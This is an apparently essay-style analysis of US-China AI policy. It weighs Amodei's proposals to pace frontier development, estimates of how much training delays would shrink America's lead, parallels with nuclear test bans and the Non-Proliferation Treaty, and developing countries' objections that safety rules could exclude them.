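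In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and he applauds the White House for the incident channel. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backs three chip-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

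Altman has been less confident about those other ways. He said in The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* that export controls might target the wrong thing, and that "maybe people build fabs or find workarounds". If he is right, the part of Amodei's plan that is supposed to make a slower pace safe would not work.

### Does slowing down spend the lead?

Anthropic accompanied Amodei's essay with a delay to its own training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), putting off a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a much smaller part of a three-to-seven-month lead than six weeks would be, though he thinks the estimate is slightly low.

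A waiting period would slow AI development more. Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout.

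If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a two-month American delay would shorten the American lead in models by between about a third and two-thirds. They would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models and research. If half of their progress depended on this, the delay would shorten the lead by only one month. Nobody has measured the share, but whatever it is, an American slowdown shortens the lead by less than it first appears.

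Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible "to buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

A signal is credible only if an insincere government would not have sent it. A company could accept a delay of two or three days for the good publicity alone, so Beijing has little reason to be impressed by one. A real pause would be convincing because it would use up the lead. The government would have to order it, since Anthropic can resume training whenever it wants, but the president has said that he wants to leave AI alone.

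Restraint in nuclear testing has sometimes led to agreement and sometimes failed. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. An earlier moratorium had collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing. In August 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's tests, but the United States continued its own, so he resumed testing after 18 months.

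Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear testing was easy to check because an explosion scatters fallout that other countries can detect. Breaking a pause in AI research would leave no comparable evidence. Chinese officials could see that OpenAI had stopped releasing models, but they might well suspect that it was still training new ones. Placing outside evaluators in the companies would help only if Beijing trusted them, and they would presumably be American.

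The United States could offer to pause for 90 days and extend the pause if China allowed similar checks on its own companies. This would risk less than an open-ended halt. Washington would learn whether Beijing was interested while keeping most of its lead in models and nearly all of its lead in chips.

### Safety rules that keep others out

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council that "pacing the frontier" could become gatekeeping if a few set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He said this would turn a safety agenda into a strategy of exclusion. Dar wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, but he objected to "a handful of companies or capitals" making the decisions.

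Dar was partly repeating Beijing's case, but Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported that other developing countries also wanted more say in writing the rules. Delangue, who runs an American company, told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

Chinese critics add that the companies proposing the rules would profit from them. Researchers at Fudan University examined the commercial interests and political considerations behind Amodei's June essay. The critics have a point, since a well-funded company can afford elaborate testing more easily than a small one, and open-weight developers would find some of the rules especially hard to follow. But the rules may still be needed. China has safety rules of its own, and published a new version of its AI safety framework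 nine days before the Council met. It objects mostly to American companies and officials deciding who may catch up.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met the same objection. It let five countries keep their bombs and barred the other members from building any. In return, the others got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. China was one of the five, yet it condemned the treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades and joined only in 1992. An AI agreement that froze the American lead would put China among the countries held back.

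Third countries also affect Washington's leverage. American controls on rented compute depend on data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, whose governments have little interest in preserving an American lead. A ban that offers these governments nothing in return gives them a reason to ignore violations. O'Keefe's plan and Amodei's proposed incentive both include sharing AI's benefits, which would give them a reason to help.

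### Where the facts divide them

| Position | How long will the lead last? | How dangerous is AI itself? | Would China comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it, no limits | Long enough to win, if nobody slows down | Manageable at home | No |
| Widen it, then offer terms | Years, with tighter controls | Very, without time to prepare | Once it knows it cannot win |
| Trade some of it | Not long, so sell soon | Enough to justify selling chips | If Washington pays in stages and can check |
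| Separate risk from trade | Makes little difference | Enough to worry both governments | Where compliance serves it anyway |
| Mutual vulnerability | Not long enough to escape sabotage | Very, above all in a rival's hands | Out of fear |

On the first question, people disagree mostly about whether the chip lead will turn into a larger lead in models. A seven-to-one advantage in compute has so far produced a lead in models of only a few months. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect that lead to grow as AI takes over more of the research. If the gap in released models grew past a year in 2027 while China remained short of chips, that would be good evidence for their view, and selling chips to China would seem to give up much more. If the gap stayed at a few months, waiting for a decisive lead would look like a mistake.

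The danger of AI has to be weighed against the danger of losing to China. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points. The slowdown would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible will easily accept that. Bessent, who says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, apparently would not, so the two could want opposite policies even if they agreed on every probability.

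Whether China would comply depends heavily on what Washington asks for. Trump and Amodei make their strongest argument when they doubt that China would keep to a strict limit on training, which it could break in secret, but Khalid and Welch ask for things that require much less trust. A joint trial of monitoring equipment would test part of this disagreement without reducing either side's lead much.
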